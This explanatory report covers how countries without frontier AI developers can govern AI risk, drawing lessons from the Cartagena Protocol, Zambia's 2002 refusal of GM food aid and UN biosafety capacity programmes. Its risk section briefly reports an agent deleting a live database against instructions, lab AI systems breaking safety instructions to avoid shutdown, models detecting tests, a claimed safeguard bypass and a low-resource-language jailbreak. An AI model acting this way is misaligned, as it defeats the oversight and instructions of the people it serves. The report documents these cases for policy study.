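# Building capacity to govern frontier AI risk in countries without frontier developers

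## States that use frontier AI but do not build it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence systems at a given time. These systems write software, answer expert questions in science and translate between languages. Some work as agents, using other programs to carry out long tasks with little human supervision. The frontier moves as companies release better models, so no fixed list of products or amount of computing power defines it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, also defines the term by capability but includes specialised models and robots.

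Nearly all frontier developers, the companies that train frontier AI, are in the United States or China. The American ones include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so the last figure probably overstates the rest of the world's share of frontier development. The report also found that the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and everyone else 10%.

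A non-developer state is a country with no frontier developer under its jurisdiction. Almost every member of the United Nations is one. They include the Netherlands, whose company ASML has at least 80% of the world market for the most advanced chip-printing machines. They also include many countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America where *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fewer than one person in ten uses AI.

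These states have little say over how frontier models are trained, mostly because training happens outside their territory. A country's law covers the people, companies and machines within its borders, and the products on sale there. Developers train their models in data centres abroad, and they choose the training data, the safeguards and the conditions of release before the product reaches these countries. The European Union can attach conditions to sale because few companies want to lose its market. A small country that tried the same might have to go without the product. Outside governments also see little of the evidence on safety. According to the United Nations panel, government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

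### Three routes to catastrophic harm

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm ranging from thousands of deaths, or the loss of a large share of national income, to global disaster. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) uses a narrower definition that includes only risks of serious damage to human wellbeing on a global scale. The broader definition suits a national government better, since an attack that ruined one country's banks would be a catastrophe there even if it did little harm elsewhere.

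Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which include effects on labour markets and human autonomy. The first two categories apply directly to a state that gets its AI from abroad, but the third main risk for such a state is dependence on foreign systems that it cannot replace.

Misuse by people is the best documented of the three, above all in computer security. In the spring of 2026 developers gave selected organisations early access to models that could find software flaws by themselves. The United Nations panel describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and, with the help of such models, 423 in April 2026. The same ability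 helps both defenders and attackers, so it matters who gets it first. FinDev Gateway (2026), a website on financial services for poor households, noted that the early users were mostly large American technology companies and major financial institutions. It said it was unclear whether the protection would ever extend to mobile money operators and community banks in developing countries.

The evidence on biological weapons is thinner. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. It is still unclear how much they would help in practice. An epidemic started with such help would cross borders, even into countries that do not use AI.

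Safeguards against misuse also tend to be weaker in languages with little digital text. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) cites a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism to a user who asked in Zulu. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the United Nations panel still found this general pattern in July 2026.

The second route does not require anyone to intend harm. A system may fail, or it may be misaligned, meaning that it acts on aims its makers and users did not intend. Ordinary failures can be specific to a place. The United Nations panel gives the example of machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A developer in California is unlikely to notice such an error, which could well harm patients at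 a hospital in Mekelle. Agents can also fail in another way, because they take actions as well as answer questions. The World Internet Conference recounts that in July 2025 an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had told it to pause changes to the code.

Neither error was close to catastrophic. A failure could be catastrophic if many hospitals, banks or power companies relied on the same model and it failed them all at once, or if people completely lost control of a highly capable system. The evidence on loss of control so far comes largely from laboratories, where AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, which makes reassuring test results harder to trust. Nobody yet understands well what would trigger a real loss of control. If it happened,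 a non-developer state would have had no part in the decisions that led to it and no way to stop it.

Dependence is the third route, and an example occurred in June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, in or outside the United States, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order did not specify the security concern. The company switched off both models for every customer because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and access returned the next day. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's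 advanced AI models* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also received a request to limit a new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners.

This episode did modest harm because it lasted less than three weeks and customers could switch to Anthropic's other models or to its competitors. Such a cutoff could be catastrophic only if a country ran its payments or hospitals on one model with no substitute ready. But the order showed that a foreign government can stop the supply within hours, without having to tell users why. Open-weight models are a partial remedy, since no one can withdraw a copy that a country already holds. However, anyone can remove the safeguards from such a copy, and the developer cannot see or stop the misuse.

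### What governance capacity consists of

Governance capacity is what a state needs to reach a decision and enforce it: a legal mandate, technical staff and expertise, money, information, and the authority to make others comply. A state can have several of these and still be unable to act because it lacks another. South Africa's large banks have security teams and budgets, and their supervisors have legal powers over them. Yet after Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026 and limited access to about 40 organisations, the South African news site TechCentral reported that the big banks were scrambling to work out what the model meant for their defences. They lacked information, and no South African law could compel a company in San Francisco to supply it.

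The same unevenness appears in the World Internet Conference's grades for 24 countries, which cover 22 indicators of readiness for frontier AI risks and use public evidence up to 31 August 2026. Sixteen countries had relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards. Only six had such arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, and five for controlling what AI systems may do once in use. Countries have developed rules faster than the means to check compliance. The sample leans towards rich countries, with 13 high-income countries and only three from the lower-middle or low-income groups. The grades also rely on public documents, which are better evidence that an arrangement exists than that it works.

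Technical staff are scarce nearly everywhere. The United Nations panel judges that most governments in advanced economies lack people who can keep up with the technology, so poorer states are competing for specialists whom richer states cannot find either. Wiaterek and colleagues therefore want African countries to pool their specialists in a permanent regional task force, which would test systems in local conditions and gather evidence on local harms. The task force could supply expertise and information sooner than dozens of separate national offices, but each government would retain the authority to order a bank or a hospital to stop using a system. Outside help with expertise, information or authority, whether through money, training or legal drafting, is called capacity building.

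### Where a non-developer state can act

States that do not build frontier AI have the most immediate control over how it is bought and deployed. A government buys AI for its own ministries and licenses many of the banks, hospitals and power companies that also buy it. It can require these buyers to test a system in the local language before use, give a person the power to override it, and have a fallback in case the service stops. The United Nations panel holds that evaluators should examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, users and surroundings, not just the model. This approach suits non-developer states because everything except the model is within their reach. But procurement rules do not cover citizens who use a chatbot at home or criminals who download a model.

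Some states also have data centres and can set conditions for what companies do in them. Abungu and colleagues argued in 2023 that the domestic rules of countries such as India would matter a great deal if developers trained highly capable systems there. By then, India had deployed 18 supercomputers under a national programme, four of which ranked among the world's 500 fastest. Abungu and colleagues saw similar opportunities to regulate wherever local workers rate a model's answers during training or local programmers modify open-weight models. The argument depends on where the machines are. Two countries hold 90% of the computing power in the largest clusters, so most non-developer states have very little to regulate.

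A state can protect its own infrastructure without a developer's consent. It can patch old software, keep backups offline, rehearse for the loss of a payment system and watch for unusual outbreaks of disease. These measures help whether the harm comes from an attacker, a faulty model or a withdrawn service, and they would be worth having even if the worst fears about AI proved wrong. They also cost money every year. Around 40% of the countries in the World Internet Conference sample had relatively stable arrangements for emergency response and recovery.

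States also have votes and seats in international bodies. All 193 members of the United Nations met in Geneva in July 2026 for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). In the same month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a study of AI policy in Africa, argue that risks such as misaligned systems and concentrated power are more than any national parliament can handle alone, which makes such meetings necessary. The meetings may not be effective, since the Geneva dialogue cannot give orders to a company. Abungu and colleagues are more hopeful because developing countries have shaped global rules on climate and on patents for medicines, but this is an analogy with fields in which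 no two countries held nearly all of the technology.

### The comparison with genetically modified crops

African governments have dealt with an imported technology of disputed risk before, in genetically modified organisms (GMOs). These are organisms whose genes scientists have altered by modern biotechnology, such as maize with a bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to certain insects (the treaty term is "living modified organism"). A national biosafety framework is a country's policy, law, institutions, risk assessment procedures and public participation rules for GMOs. Under such a framework, regulators can allow a confined field trial, in which researchers study a small, isolated planting of a modified crop before any general release. If the results satisfy the regulators, they can then allow an environmental release, which is permission to grow the crop outside confinement.

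Africa's experience with genetically modified crops is useful because it resembles the situation with AI in many ways. Foreign companies developed most of the early varieties, and scientists, campaigners and governments disagreed about the danger. A treaty, the Cartagena Protocol, has governed the movement of living modified organisms across borders since September 2003. Over some twenty-five years, donors paid for draft laws, laboratories and training, and evaluators then examined what the money had achieved. AI programmes are much too young for a similar evaluation. Some states reached decisions on the crops, while others fell into regulatory paralysis, meaning that they had rules or institutions but could not reach a final, enforceable yes or no. One limit of the comparison is that customs officers can stop a shipment of maize but not an AI service delivered over the internet.

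## The Cartagena Protocol and Zambia's refusal of food aid in 2002

African governments helped write the international rules on genetically modified crops when hardly any of their farmers grew them. *Governing Agricultural Biotechnology in Africa* (Clark, Mugabe and Smith) reports that farmers worldwide planted 52.6 million hectares of these crops in 2001, with 74% of that land in the United States and Canada. South Africa was the only notable grower in Africa. Most developing countries also had few scientists or regulators in the field. *Regulating biotech trade* (Falkner 2000) explains that they hoped a treaty would bring them legal, financial and technical support.

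### The negotiating blocs

The Cartagena Protocol is an addition to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty on protecting species and ecosystems. *An Explanatory Guide to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (Mackenzie, Burhenne-Guilmin and colleagues, 2003) reports that some negotiators wanted the Convention to require a separate treaty on biosafety, but it only committed its members to consider one. Talks on the protocol began in Aarhus, Denmark, in July 1996. They broke down in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999 and ended in agreement in Montreal on 29 January 2000.

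Five blocs had formed by the time of the breakdown. The Miami Group consisted of six exporters of modified crops or grain: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay. It wanted a narrow treaty that left World Trade Organization (WTO) rules intact. The United States had never ratified the Convention and attended as an observer, but it led the group. Most developing countries belonged to the Like-Minded Group, which wanted strict controls. The European Union already had its own approval system and agreed with each side on different points. The Central and Eastern European countries formed another bloc, and Japan, Mexico, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland tried to broker a compromise.

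The African delegations had started preparing early, asking Ethiopia at Aarhus to write a complete draft treaty for them. The Third World Network, an advocacy organisation based in Malaysia, raised the money for the drafting and for meetings to review it, according to a library record kept by SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment programme. Some outsiders assumed that Greenpeace or another campaign group had written the text, but Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher, the Ethiopian biologist who led the African delegations, maintained in his memoir of the talks, *Biosafety negotiations*, that Africans wrote every word. He also acknowledged that the group could not have functioned without foreign friends. African telephone links were so poor that a London charity, the Gaia Foundation, had to relay messages between delegations.

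Unity mattered because each bloc had equal representation in the final talks. After Cartagena, the chairman, Colombia's environment minister Juan Mayr, held round-table sessions with two spokespersons from each bloc. Egziabher spoke for the Like-Minded Group, so countries that might have had no influence alone had as many seats as the Miami Group. He recalls that in Cartagena the American-led and European negotiators nearly settled a deal between themselves, until he pointed out that it was worthless without his group. This is his own account and it flatters him, but the Cartagena talks did fail without a deal that all the blocs could accept.

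### What the developing countries won and lost

After the negotiations broke down in 1999, Egziabher listed his group's demands and who opposed them in *Outstanding Issues of the Biosafety Negotiations*. The final treaty met some of these demands.

| Demand | Result in the final treaty |
|---|---|
| Prior consent for every kind of living modified organism | Prior consent only for organisms meant for release into the environment, such as seed |
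| The same procedure for grain sold as food or feed | A separate and lighter procedure |
| Risk assessment of products made from modified organisms, such as flour | No import procedure for products that are no longer alive |
| A precaution clause in the operative articles | Granted, for both seed and grain |
| Rules on liability for damage | A promise to start negotiating them, with the aim of finishing in four years |
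| Social and economic effects as grounds for a decision | Allowed, but only for effects that arise from harm to biodiversity |
| No trade with countries outside the treaty | Trade allowed if it is consistent with the treaty's objective |
| Payment for risk assessment by the exporting side | Granted, if the importing country requires it |

Europe's position explains much of this result. Egziabher's group did not get liability rules, and he complained that the European Union and the Miami Group both opposed them because they expected to export modified organisms. He also accused the Europeans of giving way on precaution. By January 2000, however, the European Union, the compromise bloc and the Central and Eastern Europeans had all joined the developing countries in supporting the precaution clause, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 January 2000* (2000). Only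 the Miami Group opposed the clause, and it eventually gave in.

The developing countries got part of what they wanted on the treaty's scope, against the opposition of both rich blocs. The draft from Cartagena had left medicines, laboratory organisms and goods in transit almost entirely outside the treaty. Falkner reported that when the Like-Minded Group reopened the matter, some observers took it for a bargaining tactic. Egziabher said the group did so because the draft would have prevented future meetings of the member states from ever discussing those organisms. The final text covers all living modified organisms that may harm biodiversity, and most of the exemptions apply only to the consent procedure. The negotiations therefore give some support to Abungu and colleagues' view that developing countries can shape rules for technologies they do not make, although here they did best when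 a rich bloc wanted the same thing.

### Advance informed agreement, step by step

The *2000 Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Centre for International Law, 2000) works mainly through advance informed agreement. Before the first shipment of a modified organism arrives, the importing country must receive information about the organism and have the chance to refuse it. The procedure applies to organisms intended for release into the environment, such as maize seed for planting.

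The exporting country first notifies the importing country's authority in writing, or requires the exporter to do so. The notification must describe the organism, the genetic change and the intended use, and include an existing risk assessment. The exporting country's law must make the exporter responsible for the accuracy of this information.

The importing country then has 90 days to acknowledge the notification and state whether it will follow its own law or the treaty's procedure. It must have the risks to biodiversity assessed by scientifically sound methods, taking human health into account. It may require the exporter to do the assessment and the notifier to pay for it. This helps a poor country with the cost, but the country still needs someone who can evaluate the result critically, since the exporter benefits from a favourable one.

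Within 270 days of receiving the notification, the importing country must approve the import, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline by a stated period. Days spent waiting for requested information do not count toward the 270. The country must give reasons unless it approves without conditions. It may change its decision if new scientific evidence appears. An exporter with new evidence can ask for a review, and the country must respond within 90 days.

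If the importing country misses a deadline, its silence does not count as consent. The developing countries cared about this rule because an overworked ministry could otherwise have let in a crop by failing to answer a letter. But the rule also makes indecision easy, because a government that never answers keeps the crop out as effectively as one that has studied the evidence and refused, even though it breaks its duty to reply. The treaty does little to help regulators who are unable to reach a decision.

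### Refusal under scientific uncertainty

Under the precaution clause in Article 10, a lack of scientific knowledge about how much harm an organism might do "shall not prevent" the importing country from taking a decision to avoid or reduce that harm. The Miami Group had argued that mentions of precaution in the preamble, the objective and the annex on risk assessment were enough. The developing countries wanted the clause in the article on decisions because officials rely on that article when they refuse a shipment.

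The clause permits a government to refuse but does not require it to. The treaty also requires every decision to follow its rules on risk assessment, so a government may act on incomplete science but must examine the science that exists. The clause sets no date by which a cautious refusal must end. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, negotiators deleted proposed wording on reviewing such measures once more evidence became available, although the general right to ask for a review remains.

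A country that refused an import under the Protocol could still face a trade complaint. Falkner noted that under the American reading of WTO food safety rules, the country restricting trade bears the burden of scientific proof. The Protocol's preamble states that the Protocol does not change existing obligations, but also that it is not subordinate to other agreements. The negotiators chose this wording because they could not agree on which treaty should prevail.

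### The lighter rules for grain

The treaty exempts modified grain for food, feed or processing from advance informed agreement, so nobody has to notify each importing country before the first shipment. Such grain made up the vast majority of trade in modified organisms. The Miami Group argued that it posed no significant environmental threat and that separating modified from ordinary harvests would be very costly. Under Article 11, a country that approves a modified crop for its own market must instead tell other members within 15 days through the Biosafety Clearing-House, a shared information system.

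An importing country can still refuse grain under its own law, and the precaution clause applies here too. A developing country without such a law can announce that it will assess the risk of first imports and decide on them within 270 days. But the work shifts to the importer's officials, who must follow the Clearing-House, notice a new approval and act on it before the grain is shipped. The labelling rule is also weak, since exporters must declare only that a cargo "may contain" modified organisms. Delegates accepted this concession in the last hours of the negotiations, and the Third World Network described those from developing countries as close to tears over it.

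Organisms in transit, or kept in closed facilities such as laboratories, also need no advance agreement, though a country may regulate them itself. The treaty does not apply to trade in human medicines that other international agreements or organisations cover.

### Information, assistance and the African model law

Members must also publish their biosafety laws, final decisions and summaries of risk assessments in the Clearing-House. A company may ask a government to keep commercial information confidential, but not the general description of the organism, the summary of its risks or the emergency plans. A small country can therefore learn from another regulator's work, though it still has to judge whether those findings apply to its own soils, insects and wild plants.

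The treaty's promise of capacity building is much vaguer. Members "shall cooperate" in developing staff and institutions in poorer countries, but the text names no sum. Falkner read the careful wording as a sign that donors wanted to avoid open-ended obligations. Funding did follow, chiefly through a United Nations programme to draft national biosafety frameworks. Both sides had known how large the need was. The American negotiator Enright recalled in *United States* that most developing countries had no experience of modern biotechnology and felt ill-equipped to review it.

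African governments meanwhile tried to recover at home some of what they had lost in Montreal. The Organisation of African Unity, which became the African Union in 2002, prepared a model law on biotechnology safety for its members to adapt. The model law is stricter than the Protocol. It requires labelling, as well as approval for grain and for products made from modified organisms, and it imposes strict liability, a duty to pay for harm caused without proof of fault. The Protocol allows members to be stricter as long as they respect its provisions and their other international obligations. But a model law binds nobody until a parliament enacts a version of it, and checking processed food for modified ingredients takes more laboratories and inspectors than checking seed.

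### Zambia in 2002

Zambia had to decide whether to accept genetically modified grain before the Protocol was in force and before the country had its own biosafety law. After poor harvests, it declared a national disaster on 29 May 2002. According to Mantell (2002), the World Food Programme, the United Nations' food aid agency, raised its estimate of people in dire need in southern Africa from 12.8 million to 14.4 million. Mantell put the number in Zambia at about 2.3 million, while the Mail & Guardian, a South African newspaper, put it at three million.

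The United States offered maize through the agency. The shipments contained both genetically modified and ordinary maize because American suppliers routinely mix the two. The Zambian government at first seemed ready to accept the maize and told people there was no need for alarm, as CorpWatch's *Zambia* reported in mid-2002. Scientists were already worried that a country without a biosafety framework would struggle to monitor the grain.

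The government held a national consultation in Lusaka on 12 August. Almost everyone who spoke opposed modified food, according to Times Higher Education's *Debate is 'suppressed' as Zambia turns down GM food*. Two scientists from the University of Zambia argued for it, and the state broadcaster then cancelled their part in a televised debate. Other Zambian scientists said they lacked the expertise to judge the food's safety and the resources to monitor it. President Levy Mwanawasa called the maize "poison", but he agreed to send a team of scientists and economists, without the two University of Zambia scientists, to South Africa, Europe and the United States.

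The team concluded that safety studies were inconclusive and advised refusal as a precaution, according to *ISIS on the GM food aid crisis*, published by GMWatch, a group that campaigns against modified crops. On 29 October the agriculture minister, Mundia Sikatana, announced that Zambia would not accept the maize. BBC News' *Famine-hit Zambia rejects GM food aid* (2002) quoted him as basing the decision on "the precautionary principle". The Mail & Guardian noted that the government had not published the scientists' report, so Zambians could not check the reasoning when the decision was announced.

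It is hard to establish how far the evidence drove the decision. In *Zambia's GM food fear traced to UK*, Coghlan (2003) reports one Zambian scientist's view that the main reason was doubts voiced by the British Medical Association, the doctors' professional body. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg pointed to trade. In his account, summarised in a University of Pittsburgh lecture, British supermarkets warned a Zambian vegetable exporter that the food aid could endanger its sales of organic baby corn, and growers took their worries to the president. Both influences came from Britain, and a government with more expertise of its own might have been better able to weigh them.

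The five other countries in the emergency, Lesotho, Malawi, Mozambique, Swaziland and Zimbabwe, accepted genetically modified food aid in some form. Zimbabwe had turned away 10,000 tons earlier in the year. Zimbabwe and Malawi now insisted that the grain be milled into meal, which cannot be planted. Maize meal is not a living organism under the Protocol's definitions, so these governments were relying on a safeguard that the treaty does not provide.

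### The arguments over the refusal

The best argument for refusing whole grain was that people would plant it. Clark and colleagues cite World Food Programme surveys from September 2002 in which more than 70% of households in Zambia and Malawi had no cereal seed, which gave them good reason to save some of the donated maize for planting. Maize pollen spreads by wind, so modified plants could have crossed with local varieties, and Zambia could not track the spread. The Third World Network also stressed that Zambia might lose export markets in Europe, which would have cost farmers income long after the drought. Environmental and development groups praised Zambia for asserting its sovereignty against American pressure.

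Milling would have dealt with most of this, but not with the question of health, on which the government had less evidence. Maize is Zambia's staple, so people there would have eaten more of it than most Americans did. But consumers in the exporting countries had been eating modified crops for several years without known harm, while the danger from hunger was immediate. Critics quoted in the Mail & Guardian called the refusal "irresponsible grandstanding". American officials were even harsher about the refusal's supporters. *Fighting for Lives and Livelihoods*, a US embassy's report on a trip to Zambia, attributes to Peter Henriot, of a Jesuit centre in Lusaka, the view that some deaths from starvation would be better than ruining the future of Zambian farming, though this is an opponent's summary of his position.

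Refusing whole grain was therefore defensible, but refusing milled grain was much less so. Safety to eat, safety to plant and access to foreign markets were separate questions, and calling the grain "poison" obscured the differences between them. Clark and colleagues concluded that governments needed working procedures for assessing and managing risk. If the Protocol had been in force, it would have confirmed Zambia's right to refuse. But the 270 days it allows for a decision would have been far too long for people who were already hungry, so Zambia needed assessors in place before the ships arrived.

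It is uncertain how much harm the refusal did. ReliefWeb, a United Nations information service, carried a report that Zambia had rejected 50,000 tons of food aid and that the dispute worsened the food crisis, while GMWatch put the American shipment at 35,000 tons. The World Food Programme found other grain, including its largest consignment of unmodified food for Zambia since the refusal, and donors had by then met 85% of its regional appeal for 611 million dollars. Local people broke into stores and took some of the rejected maize, according to ENN's *Uganda learns from Zambian GM food controversy*. None of these accounts gives a death toll for the refusal, so they cannot establish whether it killed thousands of people or none.

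Zambia kept its ban after the emergency. In 2004 the deputy agriculture minister, Chance Kabaghe, told reporters that the country was not ready to accept modified food without proper research on its effects, The Namibian reported. A country with few researchers can remain in that position for a long time, because the uncertainty that justifies a refusal lasts until someone does the research to reduce it. Egziabher, who had done much to win the right to refuse, argued in 2003 that developing countries must build the capacity to handle the risks "no matter how costly". When the Protocol's members discussed new guidance on risk assessment in 2025, Uganda, Zimbabwe and Namibia asked them to concentrate on capacity building instead, according to the Third World Network.

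## The UN programme to draft national biosafety frameworks

The largest capacity-building programme for the Cartagena Protocol came from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund that pays for environmental projects in developing countries. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) ran nearly all of the GEF's biosafety projects. Their main purpose was to have each country draft a national biosafety framework, so that rules and procedures would be ready when the treaty took effect.

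The GEF started with a pilot in 18 countries in 1997, during the treaty talks. In November 2000, ten months after the agreement in Montreal, its council approved $26.1 million for up to 100 countries to draft frameworks, and later added 30 more countries. Twelve countries, including Cameroon, Kenya, Namibia and Uganda, received larger grants to put their frameworks into practice. Another $13.5 million went to connecting countries to the Biosafety Clearing-House. According to the GEF Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of GEF Support for Biosafety* (2006), the fund had allocated $59.4 million in all.

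By June 2005 a United Nations University study had identified about $157 million allocated since 1999 to biosafety projects in developing countries and countries moving to market economies. GEF grants and recipient governments' contributions to GEF-funded projects made up about 55% of this, and some 16 other agencies provided the rest. The evaluators found that the donors cooperated little and that nobody knew much about where their projects overlapped.

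### How a country drafted its framework

UNEP supplied a toolkit of written modules that took officials through the work, beginning with how to set up the project. The government first named an agency to take legal responsibility. That agency appointed a full-time national coordinator, in consultation with UNEP, and set up a national coordinating committee to guide the drafting and approve the final text.

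Committees had 10 to 15 members on average. Most came from ministries such as agriculture, environment, health, trade and justice, with one or two from universities, companies, or consumer and farmers' associations. Campaign groups were rarely included, and in some countries even the ministries of health, agriculture or trade were missing. The coordinator had to keep the members working together while ministries fought over who would control the new system.

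The plan had three phases of six months each. In the first, the national team surveyed the country's use of biotechnology, its existing laws, its experts and opportunities to share risk assessment with neighbouring countries. In the second, it analysed the results, built databases and held workshops for officials and the public. In the third, it drafted a policy, a law and guidelines for assessing risk, and published them together as the national biosafety framework.

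The finished framework was only a proposal. After the 18 months, a parliament still had to pass the law, a ministry had to issue regulations under it, and someone had to hire the people who would judge applications.

### The money and the time

The GEF's council asked for an evaluation in November 2004, after critics accused the programme of favouring either the biotechnology industry or its opponents. The evaluators, mostly outside consultants, visited 11 countries, including Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Morocco and Uganda. They reviewed eight more, mostly by telephone, and read the 38 frameworks that countries had finished by June 2005. They judged that the programme favoured neither side. They were much less satisfied with its planning, even though the 38 frameworks came from the fastest countries and so probably made the programme look better than it was.

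Eighteen months was far too short for countries to draft their frameworks. The 45 countries that had finished by August 2005 took 28.4 months on average, and the African countries among them averaged 32. The evaluators expected the average for all countries to reach at least 28 to 30 months, even though UNEP had already lowered one of the main targets.

None of the GEF's grants to drafting countries could have paid for a working regulator. They ranged from $91,500 to $220,000, with a worldwide average of $145,184. The average grant would have provided about $8,100 a month over the planned 18 months, but projects took 28.4 months on average, which reduced it to about $5,100. Over the African average of 32 months, the same grant would provide about $4,500 a month. Project budgets set aside roughly $50,000 for outside experts, $15,000 for public awareness and $15,000 for databases. The remaining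 $65,000, or about $2,300 a month over 28.4 months, had to cover the coordinator, the committee, training and everything else. Governments added $74,762 on average, which raised the total to about $7,700 a month over the same period.

UNEP's own staff were also stretched. UNEP began with four regional coordinators, one of whom was responsible for 39 countries. By the end of August 2005, its staff had never visited 23 of the 120 countries then in the programme and had visited 62 only once. For a long time the team had no lawyer, although its main product was draft legislation.

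The toolkit was supposed to make up for some of this. According to the GEF Office of Monitoring and Evaluation's *Evaluation of GEF's Support to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2005), a fuller draft of the same evaluation, a university in Amsterdam sent a questionnaire about the toolkit to 500 people in 30 countries. Of the 102 who replied, 79% called it useful or very useful. But based on their own interviews, the evaluators rated its fit with national needs as low in seven of the 11 countries where they asked. Several modules arrived too late to be of much use, and hardly anyone beyond the coordinator and a few committee members read them. The interviews are the better guide, because the survey had a low response rate and its respondents were probably the people most involved.

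### Draft laws and short courses

All 38 frameworks contained at least some draft legislation, and nearly all of it covered the treaty's basic procedure for deciding on imports. But fewer than 40% of the frameworks dealt with preventing and punishing illegal shipments, and 45% dealt with accidental ones. Four of the 14 African frameworks the evaluators checked had no procedure for food, feed and grain. Zambia had to judge such imports in 2002, and the evaluators expected these laws to be used first for food shipments, often aid.

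Many of the drafts were also better suited to richer countries. Every new draft law provided for a full scientific advisory committee and new institutions, but 62% of the countries the evaluators checked were so short of scientists and equipment that such bodies would be hard to staff. Most governments already had some system for inspecting food, quarantining plants or assessing environmental impact, but few projects explored whether the existing inspectors could also handle modified organisms. The evaluators suggested that a country expecting mainly food imports might do better with a shorter law limited to the few provisions it needed.

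Most drafting projects offered only a general introductory course in risk assessment, and most of the 12 better-funded projects offered one intensive week. A week is little preparation for finding flaws in an exporter's risk assessment. UNEP had left the training of risk assessors to the stage after drafting, but most countries had no grant for that stage.

Even basic information about expertise was unreliable. Countries were supposed to list their specialists in the Clearing-House. Some with very little technical capacity listed dozens, while India and Malaysia, which had a great deal, listed none. None of the 53 countries the evaluators reviewed had posted a risk assessment there.

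The GEF's strategy called for neighbouring countries to share the work, which could have eased the shortage of specialists. UNEP held 16 regional and subregional workshops with more than 800 participants. They lasted three or four days, and most allowed no more than four people from each country. Participants valued the contacts they made, but outside the countries then joining the European Union, no region harmonised its laws or scientific procedures. Many governments had not yet settled their own policy, so they had little to offer each other in a negotiation. The regional AI task force that Wiaterek and colleagues want for Africa would need the same kind of agreement between governments.

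### Better results where capacity already existed

The evaluators grouped the 18 countries they studied by their initial experience with modified organisms. Five were already developing and regulating them, four had some research and field trials, and nine had little or no experience. The programme worked best in the first group and worst in the last. Countries with regulators could fit UNEP's advice into their existing systems, but the others needed someone to explain how the general advice applied to their own laws and ministries, and UNEP could seldom send anyone to do that.

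People in 17 countries also rated the technical advice they received. On science, risk assessment and enforcement, one country rated it high, six medium and ten low, and the lowest scores came from the countries with the least experience. The GEF Evaluation Office thought that good advice seldom reached countries when they needed it and in a form they could use, but it did not conclude that the advice was wrong. The office, now called GEF IEO, still lists the uneven effect of the uniform approach among the evaluation's main findings.

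Some of this pattern may have little to do with the help. Countries such as China, India and Mexico would probably have developed their biosafety rules without the GEF, so their progress partly reflects their starting point. The evaluation did not compare recipients with similar countries that received no help. But the low ratings from inexperienced countries do not depend on such a comparison, and they point to a real weakness in giving 130 countries much the same project.

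The uniform project was quick to start, and one set of contracts and guidance for 100 countries cost far less to run than 100 separate designs would have. The evaluators accepted that UNEP could hardly have reached so many countries otherwise, but they criticised the lack of spare money or staff to give more help to the countries that needed it.

### What remained when the grants ended

The larger grants were meant to produce regulators, so they were a better test of whether the programme could do so. *Terminal Evaluation of Selected UNEP-GEF Biosafety Implementation Projects* (Reddy and Risoli, 2012) reviewed 15 of them, which had started in 2002 or 2006 and averaged $620,000 over a planned three or four years, or roughly $13,000 to $17,000 a month. The evaluators visited eight of the countries and received completed questionnaires from 13.

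The projects were rated satisfactory overall, but only China, the Czech Republic, Lithuania and Poland had fully achieved the intended results. Of the four African countries, Cameroon had passed a law in 2003 and a decree to apply it in 2007, but had received few applications, if any. Kenya's law dated from 2009. Namibia had a law without regulations and Uganda had no law, so neither had a fully operational framework.

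The successful European countries had laboratories, established ministries and support from the European Union. Each government avoided much of the most specialised work because it could use risk assessments by the Union's scientific bodies at no extra cost. African regulators had no comparable source of risk assessments.

Training was still short under the larger grants, usually one to three days. Reddy and Risoli doubted how much a one-day workshop on risk assessment could teach a group of customs officers, veterinary laboratory staff and public health officials, but thought the workshops gave people from different agencies a common vocabulary, which made later cooperation easier. Many of these countries also received no applications, so staff had nothing to practise on and regulators had little chance to show whether they could decide one.

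Namibia, which received a second large grant, took nearly two decades to get from the pilot to regulations. It joined the pilot in 1997, adopted a biosafety policy in 1999, passed its law in 2006 and issued regulations in 2016. The project funded by the second grant began in November 2011 with $510,000 from the GEF. Norgbey and Gbedemah (2018) found in *Institutional Capacity Building Towards the Implementation of the Biosafety Act 2006* that it took 64 months instead of the planned 36. When the grant ended in March 2017, Namibia had a biosafety council, a registrar and a small biosafety unit that had grown out of the project's staff. The government had also put the unit into the national budget, so its existence no longer depended on a donor. The laboratory for detecting modified organisms was not yet working, and Namibia had too few trained people to run it.

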